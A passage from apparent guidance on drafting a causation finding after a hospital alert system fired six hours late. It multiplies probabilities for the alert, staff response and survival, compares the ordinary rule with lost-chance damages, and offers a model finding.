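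The lead should also check whether ordinary errors in the first two figures could change the answer. If the alert link might be from 0.7 to 0.9 and the response link from 0.6 to 0.8, the result could be from 0.08 to 0.43, and the finding holds across that range.

It would be different if the law paid for a lost chance of survival. Out of 100 similar patients, 40 die after late treatment. Prompt treatment would have saved 8 of them by the first physician's figure and 24 by the second's. The family's award would therefore be 8% or 24% of full damages, and the physicians' dispute would matter more to both sides than anything else in the case. The lead therefore has to write down the purpose of the finding at the start.

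Under the ordinary rule, the finding might read:

> The alert came six hours late. A sound system, as defined in the annex, would probably have alerted in time (0.8, high confidence, from reruns of the saved version). Staff would probably have acted on that alert (0.7, medium confidence, from ward records and interviews). Two physicians estimate the probability that the patient would then have lived at 0.2 and 0.6 (low confidence), and their reasons are attached in their own words. On these figures, the probability that the late alert caused her death is between 0.11 and 0.34, so we do not find it more likely than not that it did. We make no finding on whether the supplier or the hospital was at fault.

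The supplier should still repair the alert, because six hours could decide the outcome for a future patient who arrives with her organs still working.
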